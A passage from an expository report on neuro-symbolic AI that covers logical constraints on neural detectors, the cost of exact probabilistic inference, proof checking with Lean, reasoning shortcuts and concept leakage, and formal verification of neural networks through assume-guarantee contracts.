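The 90% figure is probably less serious than it sounds, because many of the violations may be missing labels rather than impossible combinations, although the paper does not count the two separately. A prediction with no labels breaks two requirements, that every box must contain an agent and that every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A typical prediction also has roughly two violations, and violations were most common with the highest cut-off, which leaves the fewest labels.

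For the soft constraint, the researchers added the term α Σ (1 − t(rᵢ)) to the loss, where t(rᵢ) is the degree of truth of requirement i and α is the weight of the term. They tried three kinds of fuzzy logic and α values of 1, 10 and 100. The accuracy of the boxes and labels, scored from 0 to 100, often improved, by up to 1.4 points. But the number of predictions that broke a requirement did not fall significantly.

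For the hard constraint, the researchers left the detectors unchanged and used a solver to correct each prediction afterwards. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, accuracy always fell slightly, because this rule ignores which labels are more likely to be right. If a light is labelled both red and green, for example, removing either label counts as one change. The researchers then set a larger penalty for changing a label that the detector usually gets right, or one it was confident about. With these penalties, accuracy never fell, and no prediction broke a requirement.

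The best system combined both methods. Its accuracy rose from 30.8 to 31.8, and the share of predictions that broke a requirement fell from at least 92% to zero. The detectors are now old, and the published scores come from the best of several settings, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The drop in violations is much larger and follows from how the methods work.

Zero violations means only that the system obeyed these 243 requirements. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept a requirement only if all the human labels in the dataset satisfied it. Some labels were wrong, so they dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) gives another example, that a vehicle cannot be both incoming and outgoing, and argues that any real application would need such rules. The requirements also restrict only how the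 system describes a scene, not how a car drives.

### The cost of exact inference

The solver in ROAD-R needed about a millisecond at most per correction, even though no known method solves this type of problem quickly in every case. The solver only has to find one good combination, while DeepProbLog has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to an answer, which is usually harder. For example, two ten-digit numbers have 10²⁰ possible combinations of digits.

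Variables add to the computation because, as Fenske and colleagues point out, many systems turn rules in first-order logic into a large propositional formula. For 1,000 people, the rule about parents becomes a million separate rules. More expressive rules therefore tend to make inference slower.

DeepProbLog and semantic probabilistic layers reduce the computation by translating the rules into a circuit that shares intermediate results. To add two ten-digit numbers, a circuit can work column by column, as people do on paper. Each column has 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so ten columns need about 2,000 cases instead of 10²⁰. A circuit's running time is proportional to its size. But some rules have no small circuit, and translating them can take too much time or memory.

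In the digit experiment, building a circuit took 0.01 seconds on average, and running it with the network took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game, the largest program that Manhaeve and colleagues tested, these times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. Questions of the same form can share a circuit, so the whole digit experiment needed only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum.

When an exact calculation is too slow, there are several ways to approximate it:

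- Keep only the most likely combinations. In the digit example, keeping only the pair 1 and 2 gives 0.28 instead of 0.46. The result is never too high, but training then ignores the other pair.
- Draw combinations at random and count how many give the answer. With 100 draws, the estimate of 0.46 would typically be off by about 0.05. If an answer has a probability of 0.001, 100 draws will usually miss it altogether.
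- Train another network to predict the result of the calculation. This is fast, but it adds a new source of errors.
- Use degrees of truth, which need only one pass through the formula. The price is that they ignore connections between its parts. If a has the value 0.5, "a or not a" has a probability of 1, but a truth of only 0.75 in the logic above.

A system can use an approximation and still enforce a hard constraint. To find the most likely answer quickly, Ahmed and colleagues follow the strongest branch at some points in the circuit instead of adding up all the branches. This may miss the most likely answer, but every branch leads to an answer that the constraint permits.

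### Language models and proof checkers

A proof checker doesn't need to add up possibilities, because it checks only one proposed proof at a time. The best-known system that uses one is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025. According to Belle and Marcus, it uses a language model to feed a search through formal proofs in Lean, a language and program for writing and checking mathematics.

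The network passes on discrete symbols, namely proof steps written in Lean. Lean returns either what remains to prove or an error. An exchange to prove "q and p" from the assumption "p and q" could run as follows.

1. The network proposes splitting the goal in two. Lean returns the goals q and p.
2. For q, the network proposes the right half of the assumption. Lean accepts this, so only p remains.
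3. For p, the network proposes the right half again. Lean returns an error, because the right half is q.
4. The network proposes the left half. Lean accepts it and reports that nothing remains to prove.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. The network learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether its proofs passed Lean's checker. For each of the hardest problems, the system also generated variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

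At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one. A related system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean, and the computation took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

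A year later, a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary English, so a language model no longer needs a proof checker to get a high score. But people had to grade Gemini's proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided that the small program at the core of Lean has no errors. This holds however the network found the proof and however often it failed before.

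Other systems pass on a whole set of formulas or a program instead of single steps. Belle and Marcus mention language models that translate a question into logic for a solver, as in Chen's hybrid system, and others that write code for an interpreter.

AlphaProof also depends on a correct translation. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. If someone translates a problem about differences using natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

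## Does a symbolic link make the combined system more predictable?

A system can be predictable in at least three senses: its outputs always obey a stated rule, small changes in its input have small effects (it is stable), or a person can foresee what it will do with a new input. A system can have one of these properties without the others. The squaring network from 2004 always outputs x², so anyone can foresee its output, but it is unstable for large inputs. The probabilistic output layer for traffic lights never outputs "red and green", but a person can't foresee from this rule alone whether it will output "red only" or "green only".

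The argument for symbolic links is mainly about foresight. Suppose network A processes images of the road and passes symbols such as "pedestrian" to network B, which decides whether the car stops. Someone who sees the same road can work out what the car will do if four premises hold:

1. Every symbol has a fixed meaning.
2. A grounds the symbols correctly, so it outputs "pedestrian" exactly when there is a pedestrian.
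3. The rule that leads from the symbols to the car's actions is right and complete.
4. No other information about the road affects B.

Obeying a rule requires much less. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hard constraint guarantees compliance whatever the symbols mean, even if they are badly grounded. Stability is a separate question because none of the premises concerns small changes.

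### How a numerical link amplifies small changes

In the examples by d'Avila Garcez and Gabbay, the fibring function multiplies B's weights by a potential in A. Nobody has defined how a potential of 0.6 differs in meaning from one of 0.7, so this link has no fixed meanings. It can also make the system less stable. The table shows how far the output moves when the input grows by 0.1, with all the original weights and the other inputs set to 1.

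| Input | A alone (x) | Two networks (x²) | Three nested networks (x⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| From 10 to 10.1 | 0.1 | 2.01 | 406.04 |
| From 100 to 100.1 | 0.1 | 20.01 | 400,600.40 |

Each network alone has a slope of 1 everywhere, but the fibred pair has a slope of 2x, which has no upper limit. Fibring has therefore turned two stable networks into an unstable one.

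The effect is smaller in percentage terms. Going from 100 to 100.1 raises the input by 0.1% and its square by 0.2%. Whether the error matters depends on what the output is for. An error of 20 may be harmless in an estimate of 10,000, but not if the output is an angle in degrees.

A fibring function could instead select one of a few fixed sets of weights. Suppose a potential above 0.5 means "pedestrian" and selects weights that make B set a target speed of 0 km/h, while any other potential selects weights that make it set 50 km/h. Changing the potential from 0.7 to 0.8 then has no effect. Engineers also have only two versions of B to test, whereas multiplication produces a different version for every potential. Even three yes-or-no symbols would produce only eight versions.

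The problem is at the boundary, where the target speed drops from 50 to 0 as the potential rises from 0.499 to 0.501. The same change of 0.002 would move the output of the squaring network by only 0.4 at x = 100. Every threshold has this problem, because a continuous function can't get from one set of weights to another without passing through values in between. If potentials are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and camera noise shifts them by up to 0.01, noise could change the result for about 2% of images. In a video, a potential that stays close to 0.5 could make the car alternate between braking and accelerating.

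One remedy is to use two thresholds, for example braking above 0.5 but speeding up again only below 0.3. This stops the rapid switching, but a potential of 0.4 can then lead to either speed, depending on what happened before. Another remedy is to blend the two sets of weights near the boundary, which removes the jump but creates versions of B that nobody has tested. If one set of weights steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, a version halfway between them may steer straight into it.

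### Right action, wrong symbol

Researchers have studied the grounding premise more than the others and found that it often fails. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data contain images and the correct actions, but no labels for pedestrians or lights, which are expensive to produce. The network can then learn to classify every pedestrian as a red light.

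| On the road | Correct symbols | Symbols the network may learn | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Red light | red | red | stop |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red | stop |
| Both | pedestrian, red | red | stop |

The actions are right in every row, so the loss does not favour the correct symbols. The mistake appears when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would drive towards a pedestrian. Even in the ordinary car, the explanation for stopping would be false, because it would cite a red light that isn't there.

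Such a solution is a reasoning shortcut. It fits the training data as well as any solution can, but its symbols (or "concepts", in most of this research) do not match what is in the input. This is why better training would reduce ordinary errors but not shortcuts.

People are easily misled by the symbols' names. In a program that adds two digits, a programmer may define ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. Since the order doesn't affect the sum, a trained network may use the left-digit symbols for the right digit. Retraining can also change what a symbol means. If engineers retrain the car's network with a rule about stop signs, it may start to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing.

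### When shortcuts arise

Marconato and colleagues count the possible solutions with a formula:

Σ over all α of 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}.

Here g is what is really on the road, α maps g to the symbols the network reports, and β is the rule that turns symbols into an action. The expression in braces equals 1 if the actions are always right and 0 otherwise. Of the mappings for which it equals 1, one is correct and the rest are shortcuts.

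For the driving rule, g has four possible values. "Neither" must map to itself, because no other combination leads to "go". Each of the other three can map to any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. These shortcuts remain even when the training data include all four situations, so more images of the same kind would not rule them out.

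The number depends on four things: the rule, the situations in the training data, the training objective and the mappings that the network can learn. If the training data also include emergencies, in which the car must stop only for pedestrians, only 4 of the 27 mappings remain. Three of these are shortcuts, which can be wrong only about whether the light is also red when there is a pedestrian. If the network's design makes each symbol depend only on its own object, so that pedestrians can't affect "red", only the correct mapping is left. This property, called disentanglement, is hard to build into a network that processes a whole street scene at once.

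Shortcuts are easier to avoid with digits, because one network can read each image separately, but they can still occur if the training data are too limited. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6 and still get the first sum right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 determines the 5, which determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

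### Experiments and remedies

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and networks trained with the semantic loss. They trained the networks on every possible combination of inputs and kept 30 of each kind that fitted the data almost perfectly. When the task was to add two digits, between 83% and 100% of these networks had learned a shortcut, depending on the method. When the task was to say whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s, all of them had. With disentanglement, none of the networks learned a shortcut in either task.

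They then used disentangled networks on harder tasks. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases the network finds.

| Task | Method | Score for answers | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, with 16 of the 100 digit pairs in training | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| | The same, with digit labels and an entropy term | 98.2 | 98.6 |
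| Sums of a few digit pairs | DeepProbLog | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Sums and products of the same pairs | DeepProbLog | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Actions in real driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| | The same, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The entropy term rewards the network for using all the digits about equally often. In the first task, the entropy term alone raised the concept score to only 53.9 and digit labels alone did not help, but using both worked. A third remedy, training the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, helped little by itself. Learning two tasks together worked very well, but it requires a second task that uses the same concepts.

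The driving result is the most relevant to safety and the hardest to interpret. The system reported 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear, and for some actions it gave the same combination of concepts in every scene. But a network trained directly on the concept labels scored only 60.3. Shortcuts therefore probably explain about 21 points of the shortfall, and the rest comes from difficult images and poor labels.

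A larger network than those in these 2023 systems would not remove the ambiguity, because the count already assumes a network that can learn any mapping. Starting from a network that already recognises pedestrians should help, and Marconato and colleagues report that other researchers have derived bounds on the risk for pretrained networks.

A more modest aim is for the system to signal that its concepts are uncertain. If all it has learned is that a scene requires stopping, it should divide probability among "pedestrian", "red" and "both". But many systems treat the concepts as independent. If p and r are the probabilities of a pedestrian and a red light, the probability of neither is (1 − p)(1 − r). This must be 0 for "stop" to be certain, so the system must assign a probability of exactly 1 to at least one concept, even when it has no basis for choosing between them.

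### Can designers find shortcuts in advance?

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats grounding as a puzzle. Four images show the digits 0 to 3, and the only information is that the first and last add up to 3, as do the middle two. If every digit occurs once, eight assignments of digits to images fit. Labelling the second image leaves two (the paper gives four, which is right only if digits can repeat), and then labelling the first leaves one.

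They prove that checking whether a set of rules permits only the intended reading is coNP-complete. A shortcut is therefore easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out all shortcuts in every case. In practice, their searches took at most about half a second. They found between 1 and 35 shortcuts in the digit tasks when digits could repeat, and at least 10,000 in each of two driving tasks. The driving figures are upper estimates in one respect, because the search used only a few artificial examples and more would rule out some shortcuts.

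Takemura and colleagues also tested a repair method that fixes the meaning of one network output at a time. For the real driving scenes, it needed 21 fixes for 21 outputs, so the driving rule alone had determined none of the meanings. They report that the method failed on the other driving task even after 100 steps. That task also has 21 outputs, and each step of the published algorithm fixes a new one, so the method should finish after 21 steps. The failure probably comes from the code or the encoding of the task.

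Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, disputes another part of Takemura and colleagues' analysis. They treat two shortcuts as equivalent if relabelling the values turns one into the other, but they require the same relabelling for every output, which makes no sense when one output is a colour and another is a shape. Xu lets each output have its own relabelling and tests the theory on trained networks. In arithmetic tasks with handwritten digits, the networks gave the right answer with the wrong digits 94 times, always when the answer was a product equal to 0, as the theory predicted.

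This happens because if one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the answer contains no information about the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the errors moved to cases with a 7. "Pedestrian or red light" has the same structure, because if there is a pedestrian, the action contains no information about the light. Designers can look for such cases before training. However, ordinary misreadings would have produced about two-thirds of the 94 errors anyway, and the work is a preprint by a single author.

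Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, propose reducing shortcuts through the design of the link. They encode the rules and constraints together in one matrix, and find that how a system couples logic to the network strongly affects shortcuts.

### Rules that leave things out

Even with perfect grounding, how well we can predict the system depends on the rule. The theory of shortcuts assumes that the rule is correct, but a rule can be right in one setting and wrong in another, as in the ambulance example. "Stop for red lights" needs an exception for emergencies, and people may not think of it until an emergency happens.

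A rule can also be correct but too weak. "If there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" doesn't limit what the car does on an empty road, so a car that never moves would obey it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" determines the action in every case, but then the rule has to list every reason for stopping, including cyclists, fallen trees and police officers. Most constraints in tested systems only rule out certain outputs. The ROAD-R requirements, for example, permitted millions of label combinations and left the choice among them to the network.

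### Information that gets around the link

The last premise is that only the symbols affect B. This can fail even when every symbol looks right, because networks usually pass on scores rather than words. Suppose A gives a pedestrian a score of 0.91 by day and 0.93 at night. A person would read both as "pedestrian", but if B is a trained network, it can learn to treat 0.93 as a sign of darkness and lower the speed, which researchers call concept leakage. With two decimal places, there are 50 scores above 0.5, and B could respond differently to each.

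Leakage makes B's behaviour hard to predict from the symbols, and it also makes corrections unreliable. Concept bottleneck models, which pass all their information through named concepts, are meant to let people correct a wrong concept while the system is running. But correcting a concept's score from 0.4 to 1 may also change whatever else the score was encoding.

One can test for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 and checking whether B gets worse. A decline wouldn't prove leakage, though, because rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. A car should slow down at a score of 0.45 for "pedestrian", but rounding turns that score into "no pedestrian". Rounding also doesn't prevent all leakage, because 20 yes-or-no symbols have over a million combinations, and two trained networks could use unlikely ones as a code.

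Replacing a trained B with a fixed rule prevents this kind of code, because the rule uses each symbol only in the stated way. The experiments with 16 digit pairs fit this explanation. The semantic-loss system used a neural layer to predict the sums, while DeepProbLog had to calculate them from the digits. With digit labels, the entropy term and reconstruction all in use, the semantic-loss system scored 99.5 for sums and 47.2 for digits, while DeepProbLog scored 95.4 for sums and 96.2 for digits. Marconato and colleagues also attribute the difference to the extra flexibility of the neural layer.

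In a fibred network with the multiplication rule, every decimal place of the potential changes B's weights, so all the information in that number reaches B. A function that selects between two sets of weights passes on only a single yes or no. But in the 2004 design, B also has its own input. If this input includes a camera image, B can respond to the pedestrian directly, so the link no longer determines what B can detect.

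### Do discrete rules stop errors from building up?

d'Avila Garcez gives a different reason to expect predictability in a December 2025 article, *Neurosymbolic AI: towards sound reasoning and causal learning and the road to AGI*. A network that feeds its own outputs back in as inputs accumulates small numerical errors, a problem that he credits Leslie Valiant with identifying in *Robust Logics* (2000). Rules such as A → B, B → C and C → D work in the same way however long the chain is. His example is a question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". A system has to work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then find Wonder's mother.

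Discrete symbols can help by stopping small errors from accumulating. Suppose a network has to pass the value 1 along a chain, and each step lowers it by 0.02. After 26 steps the value is 0.48, which counts as 0 if the cut-off is 0.5. If the system rounds after each step, 0.98 becomes 1 again, and the value is still 1 after a million steps. But if a single step lowers the value by 0.6, rounding turns 0.4 into 0. Every later step then starts from a false symbol, without the information that the value was uncertain before rounding.

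Fibred networks with the multiplication rule have the problem that d'Avila Garcez describes. In the squaring example, each further level of nesting doubles the exponent, so ten networks compute x⁵¹². Changing the input from 1 to 1.001 then raises the output from 1 to about 1.67. Errors can also build up over time, because the formal definition overwrites B's weights. If the inputs alternate between 3 and 0.333 instead of 3 and 1/3, the weights shrink by 0.1% in each round. After 100 rounds, an input of 4 gives about 13.1 instead of 16. A fibring function that selects among fixed weights would remove both kinds of error, as long as no potential crossed the wrong threshold.

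However, numerical errors don't always grow. Over 50 steps, an error of 0.01 grows to more than 1 if each step multiplies it by 1.1, but almost disappears if each step multiplies it by 0.9. d'Avila Garcez calls the accumulation of errors inevitable, so he expects step-by-step reasoning in language models to remain unreliable. But Gemini's gold-medal proofs were long arguments in ordinary English, so a network can sometimes complete many steps correctly without formal rules.

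The benefit of exact rules also depends on the first symbol. If the system mistakes the song for "Imagine", exact rules will still lead to John Lennon's mother. If it recognises 95% of songs correctly and its rules and facts are exact, its final answers are right 95% of the time, however many steps follow. If a network performs the steps instead and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, overall accuracy falls to 93% after two steps and 78% after twenty. Exact rules therefore help much more in long chains than in short ones, but they can't correct the initial 5% of errors. They also help less when every step needs a new observation, as when DeepProbLog adds long numbers and can misread any of the digits.

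A discrete rule can even make errors accumulate. d'Avila Garcez uses towers of blocks to illustrate the rule that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. The corresponding rule for "the same height" is equally sound. But suppose a network classifies two towers as the same height whenever they differ by less than 1 cm. In a row of 51 towers, each 0.8 cm taller than the one before, it will classify every neighbouring pair as the same height. Applying the rule along the row then implies that the first and last towers are the same height, although they differ by 40 cm. The network would have classified them correctly if it had compared them directly.

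d'Avila Garcez also wants to extract rules from networks that have already been trained. He acknowledges that such rules describe a network only as far as their fidelity allows, and he calls extraction the main bottleneck of the approach, perhaps an impossible task for large language models. If the rules agree with the network on 95% of inputs, a person can reason from them without error and still be wrong about what the network will do on the other 5%.

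## Can a system of linked networks be formally verified?

Formal verification means trying to prove that a network has a given property for every input in a given set. A proof can rule out one kind of mistake without anyone having to foresee everything the network will do. For an image classifier, the property could be that the answer stays "cat", and the set could contain every image whose colour values are each within one brightness step of those in a given photo. A photo of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, the set contains 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these images, but a proof would cover them all.

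### How hard is it for one network?

Even small ReLU networks can be hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that turns logic puzzles into such networks. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c". One neuron can check this clause by computing max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output can then be 1 minus the sum of these neurons, and its second can be above 0 whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1. Any input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 solves the puzzle.

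Finding an input that breaks a linear property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so a tool that verified every ReLU network quickly could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do. Once we know which neurons are active, the network is a linear function and the search is easy, but n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity.

Tools avoid checking most of these patterns by calculating bounds on the output that hold for the whole set of inputs. If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the set into parts, or considers one neuron's active and inactive cases separately, and calculates again. At the competition in July 2026, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track with either a proof or a counterexample, though its results varied a lot between tasks.

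| Task | Parameters per network | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft on how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying photos with VGG16, an older image network | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but language models already had up to a trillion weights when Platzer (2024) wrote *Intersymbolic AI*. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the tool failed on 77 transformer cases even though the transformers were tiny. The comparison is a little unfair, because the transformer benchmark leaves out easy cases, while some VGG16 cases change only one pixel. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but the benchmark also leaves out most cases with counterexamples,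 so it would rarely expose a false proof.

### Formulas for graphs of every size

Unlike an image classifier, which has a fixed number of inputs, a graph neural network takes graphs of any size, so it is not obvious that any procedure can decide whether one of these infinitely many graphs breaks a property. According to El Harzli and colleagues, the 2024 paper by Benedikt and colleagues classifies which of these verification problems are decidable. Decidability depends on how a node combines its neighbours' values and on the activation function.

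Truncated ReLU makes verification easier because each such network has a single formula for graphs of every size, so we can check the network by checking its formula. In the earlier chain example, the network accepts a node if p ∨ ◇p ∨ ◇◇p is true there, meaning that some node within two steps has a 1. To test whether the network accepts a node only if that node or a neighbour has a 1, we look for a graph with a node where (p ∨ ◇p ∨ ◇◇p) ∧ ¬(p ∨ ◇p) is true. The chain a–b–c with a 1 only at c is a counterexample, because the formula is true at a.

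If fibring leads to uniform formulas for attention networks too, as El Harzli and colleagues hope, verification could draw on what logicians already know about the complexity of modal and fibred logics. Even then, the fibred logic might be undecidable. At present, a logical check would have to start again for every new graph and rely on formulas whose proof has a gap, so anyone who wants to verify a fibred network has to work with its arithmetic.

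### Why multiplication makes proofs harder

Bounds are easiest to calculate when the weights are fixed, because each neuron's potential is then a linear function of the previous layer. With the multiplication rule, a weight in B and the activation it multiplies can both depend on the input. In the squaring network, for example, suppose the input x lies between −1 and 2, and B's own input is 1. The simplest method replaces every number with a range and multiplies the ranges.

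| Quantity | Range from the simple method | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Potential in A, and so both weights of B | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| B's hidden neuron (weight × 1) | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| Output (weight × hidden neuron) | −2 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

The −2 comes from multiplying a weight of 2 by a hidden activation of −1, but the weight and the activation both equal x, so they can't have different values. The simple method therefore can't prove that the output, which is a square, is never negative. The range from −2 to 4 would be correct if B's two weights varied independently. Some tools, including the latest version of NNV from Vanderbilt University, can already handle varying weights, but a range for each weight does not record that the weights always change together.

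Nesting makes the problem worse. With three nested networks, which compute x⁴, the simple method gives a range of −8 to 16, while the true range is 0 to 16. With four, it gives −128 to 256 instead of 0 to 256.

Splitting the input range at 0 solves this problem. For x between −1 and 0 the simple method gives 0 to 1, and for x between 0 and 2 it gives 0 to 4, so the combined range is exact. Splitting is less effective if A then subtracts x from B's output. For x between 0 and 1, the true range of x² − x is −0.25 to 0, while the simple method gives −1 to 1. Splitting the input range into ten equal parts narrows this to −0.35 to 0.1. Ten parts are manageable for one input, but five inputs would need 100,000 combinations, and an image would need far too many to check.

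Better methods track how quantities depend on one another, and current tools accept some products because attention also contains them. The networks for power grids include quadratic functions, and α,β-CROWN settled all but one of those cases, so a few products are manageable. None of Ladner and colleagues' benchmarks is a fibred network, so there is no evidence on how well the tools would work if every weight in B changed with the input.

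### Selecting among fixed settings

Verification is much easier if the fibring function only selects among k fixed settings for B's weights, because A and B together form an ordinary feedforward network under each setting. For the car that sets its target speed according to whether the potential for "pedestrian" is above 0.5, a proof could run as follows.

1. Give B the weights for "pedestrian", and make the potential in A an additional output of the network.
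2. Ask a verification tool to find an input for which the potential is above 0.5 and the target speed is above 0.
3. Do the same for the other setting, with a potential of at most 0.5 and whatever property should hold there, such as a speed limit.
4. Check that every possible potential selects one of these settings, and that A selects the right one. For instance, one could try to prove that the potential stays above 0.5 for every small change to a given photo of a pedestrian.

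The first three steps are k ordinary verification problems. Rounding needs care because most tools model exact arithmetic, but the car's computer rounds its numbers. If the exact potential is 0.5000001, the computer may round it to 0.5 and select the other setting. One can guard against this by proving that both settings are acceptable whenever the potential is very close to 0.5.

Verification software does not always support this approach. In one competition benchmark, the original system used a tree of networks to look up database entries, and the first network's prediction determined which network ran next. The benchmark's designers found this switch "inconvenient/unsupported" to verify, so they trained one larger network to replace the tree. Any proof therefore applies to the larger network, not the original tree. The competition's new format for properties can refer to several networks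 at once, which should make such systems easier to describe.

The number of cases can also grow quickly. Ten links with three settings each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. To avoid checking them all, we need to verify the modules separately.

### Contracts between modules

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes assume-guarantee reasoning for this purpose. In its simplest form, to show that two modules together satisfy a property P, we prove that the first satisfies P under an assumption A and that the second makes A true. The main difficulty is finding an A that is strong enough for P to follow but weak enough for the second module to guarantee.

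A fibred network would need at least three contracts, because A runs both before and after B. For the squaring network, the first would be that A's potential lies between −1 and 2. The second would be that B returns a value between 0 and 4 for any such potential, and the third that the rest of A turns such a value into an acceptable output. B's contract has to include the fact that both weights equal the potential, since ranges alone would bring back the −2. More generally, the contracts for a fibred link have to specify:

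- which potentials A can produce, and what each range of potentials means if the link is symbolic;
- which weights the fibring function selects for each potential, including any relations between the weights;
- what B may assume about its own input from outside A;
- what B may return to A in each case.

If engineers retrain B, they only have to check that B still meets its contract. This is the strongest practical argument for symbolic links in verification, because a link with few settings and defined meanings is a natural place for a contract. But the same method works for any system with clear interfaces, with or without fibring.

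### A car in a crosswind

The best worked example connects a neural network to a model of a physical system instead of to another network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) considers a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind's strength changes by at most 1 per time step, and the car's position sensor is off by at most 0.25. At each step, a network f takes the current and previous sensor readings, s₁ and s₀, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity.

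The network's contract is that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

|f(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25.

This condition involves only the network, so a verification tool can check it. The rest is algebra that can be reconstructed from the model. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be three consecutive positions, e₀ and e₁ the sensor errors in the first two, and d the latest change in the wind.

1. The car's movement in one step is its velocity plus the wind. Between p₁ and p₂, this movement changes by f(s₁, s₀) + d. So p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + f(s₁, s₀) + d.
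2. By the contract, f(s₁, s₀) = −2s₁ + s₀ + r for some r between −1.25 and 1.25.
3. The readings are s₁ = p₁ + e₁ and s₀ = p₀ + e₀. If we substitute them, the positions cancel, and p₂ = d + r + e₀ − 2e₁.
4. The size of p₂ is therefore less than 1 + 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 3.

If the car starts at rest in the middle of the road with no wind, it always stays within 3 units of the middle. The next readings are then within 3.25, so the contract applies again at the next step and every later one. Tools that simulate the network and its surroundings together usually give guarantees only for a limited number of steps.

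The proof holds for every network that meets the contract. Daggitt and colleagues write the overall argument as

ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))),

where ψ is the contract, N is the network, S is the conventional software, W is the physical world and Φ is the safety property. They completed the car proof in four theorem provers. In one of these, they also verified a medical device whose behaviour changes continuously over time, which they believe is the first such proof for a neural controller in a general-purpose prover.

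Platzer advocates the same division of labour, in which people first describe the physical system in logic, then train a network to control it, and finally use logic to ensure that the learned controller is safe. He lists several projects of this kind, including one that combines the verification of a neural controller with a proof about the system it controls. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the earlier work by Teuber and others joined these two proofs by hand, so no software checked that both used the same contract.

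### Keeping the proof and the code together

Komendantskaya (2025) argues in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that one programming environment should hold the system and all its proofs. She divides the argument into a property of the network, a demonstration that the property survives the conversion between the network's numbers and real quantities, and a proof about the whole program.

Her example is a car following another that moves at constant speed. If the gap between them is p, the closing speed is v and the rear car brakes at a rate of B, the cars do not collide as long as p > v²/(2B). With a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², the rear car needs 10 m, so a gap of 12 m is enough.

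The conversion matters because networks usually work with numbers between −1 and 1. Suppose an output of −0.5 should mean braking at 5 m/s², but a programmer enters the wrong scale and the car brakes at 4 m/s². It now needs 12.5 m to stop and hits the car in front, even though the proof about the network is still correct.

The contract in this example is also stricter than a real driver would want. Because the model allows only one decision, which holds forever, the contract requires the car to brake at a rate of at least B whenever the gap is sufficient, even if the other car is a kilometre ahead. With a gap of 30 m, the car could coast for almost 2 seconds and still brake in time. Several of the projects that Platzer surveys draw on shielding, which checks a learned controller's actions while the system runs and so gives the controller more freedom within safe limits.

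Daggitt and colleagues write each contract only once, in a language called Vehicle. Its software translates the contract into a training loss, queries for a verification tool and a statement for a theorem prover. This reduces the risk that the parts of the proof refer to different properties.

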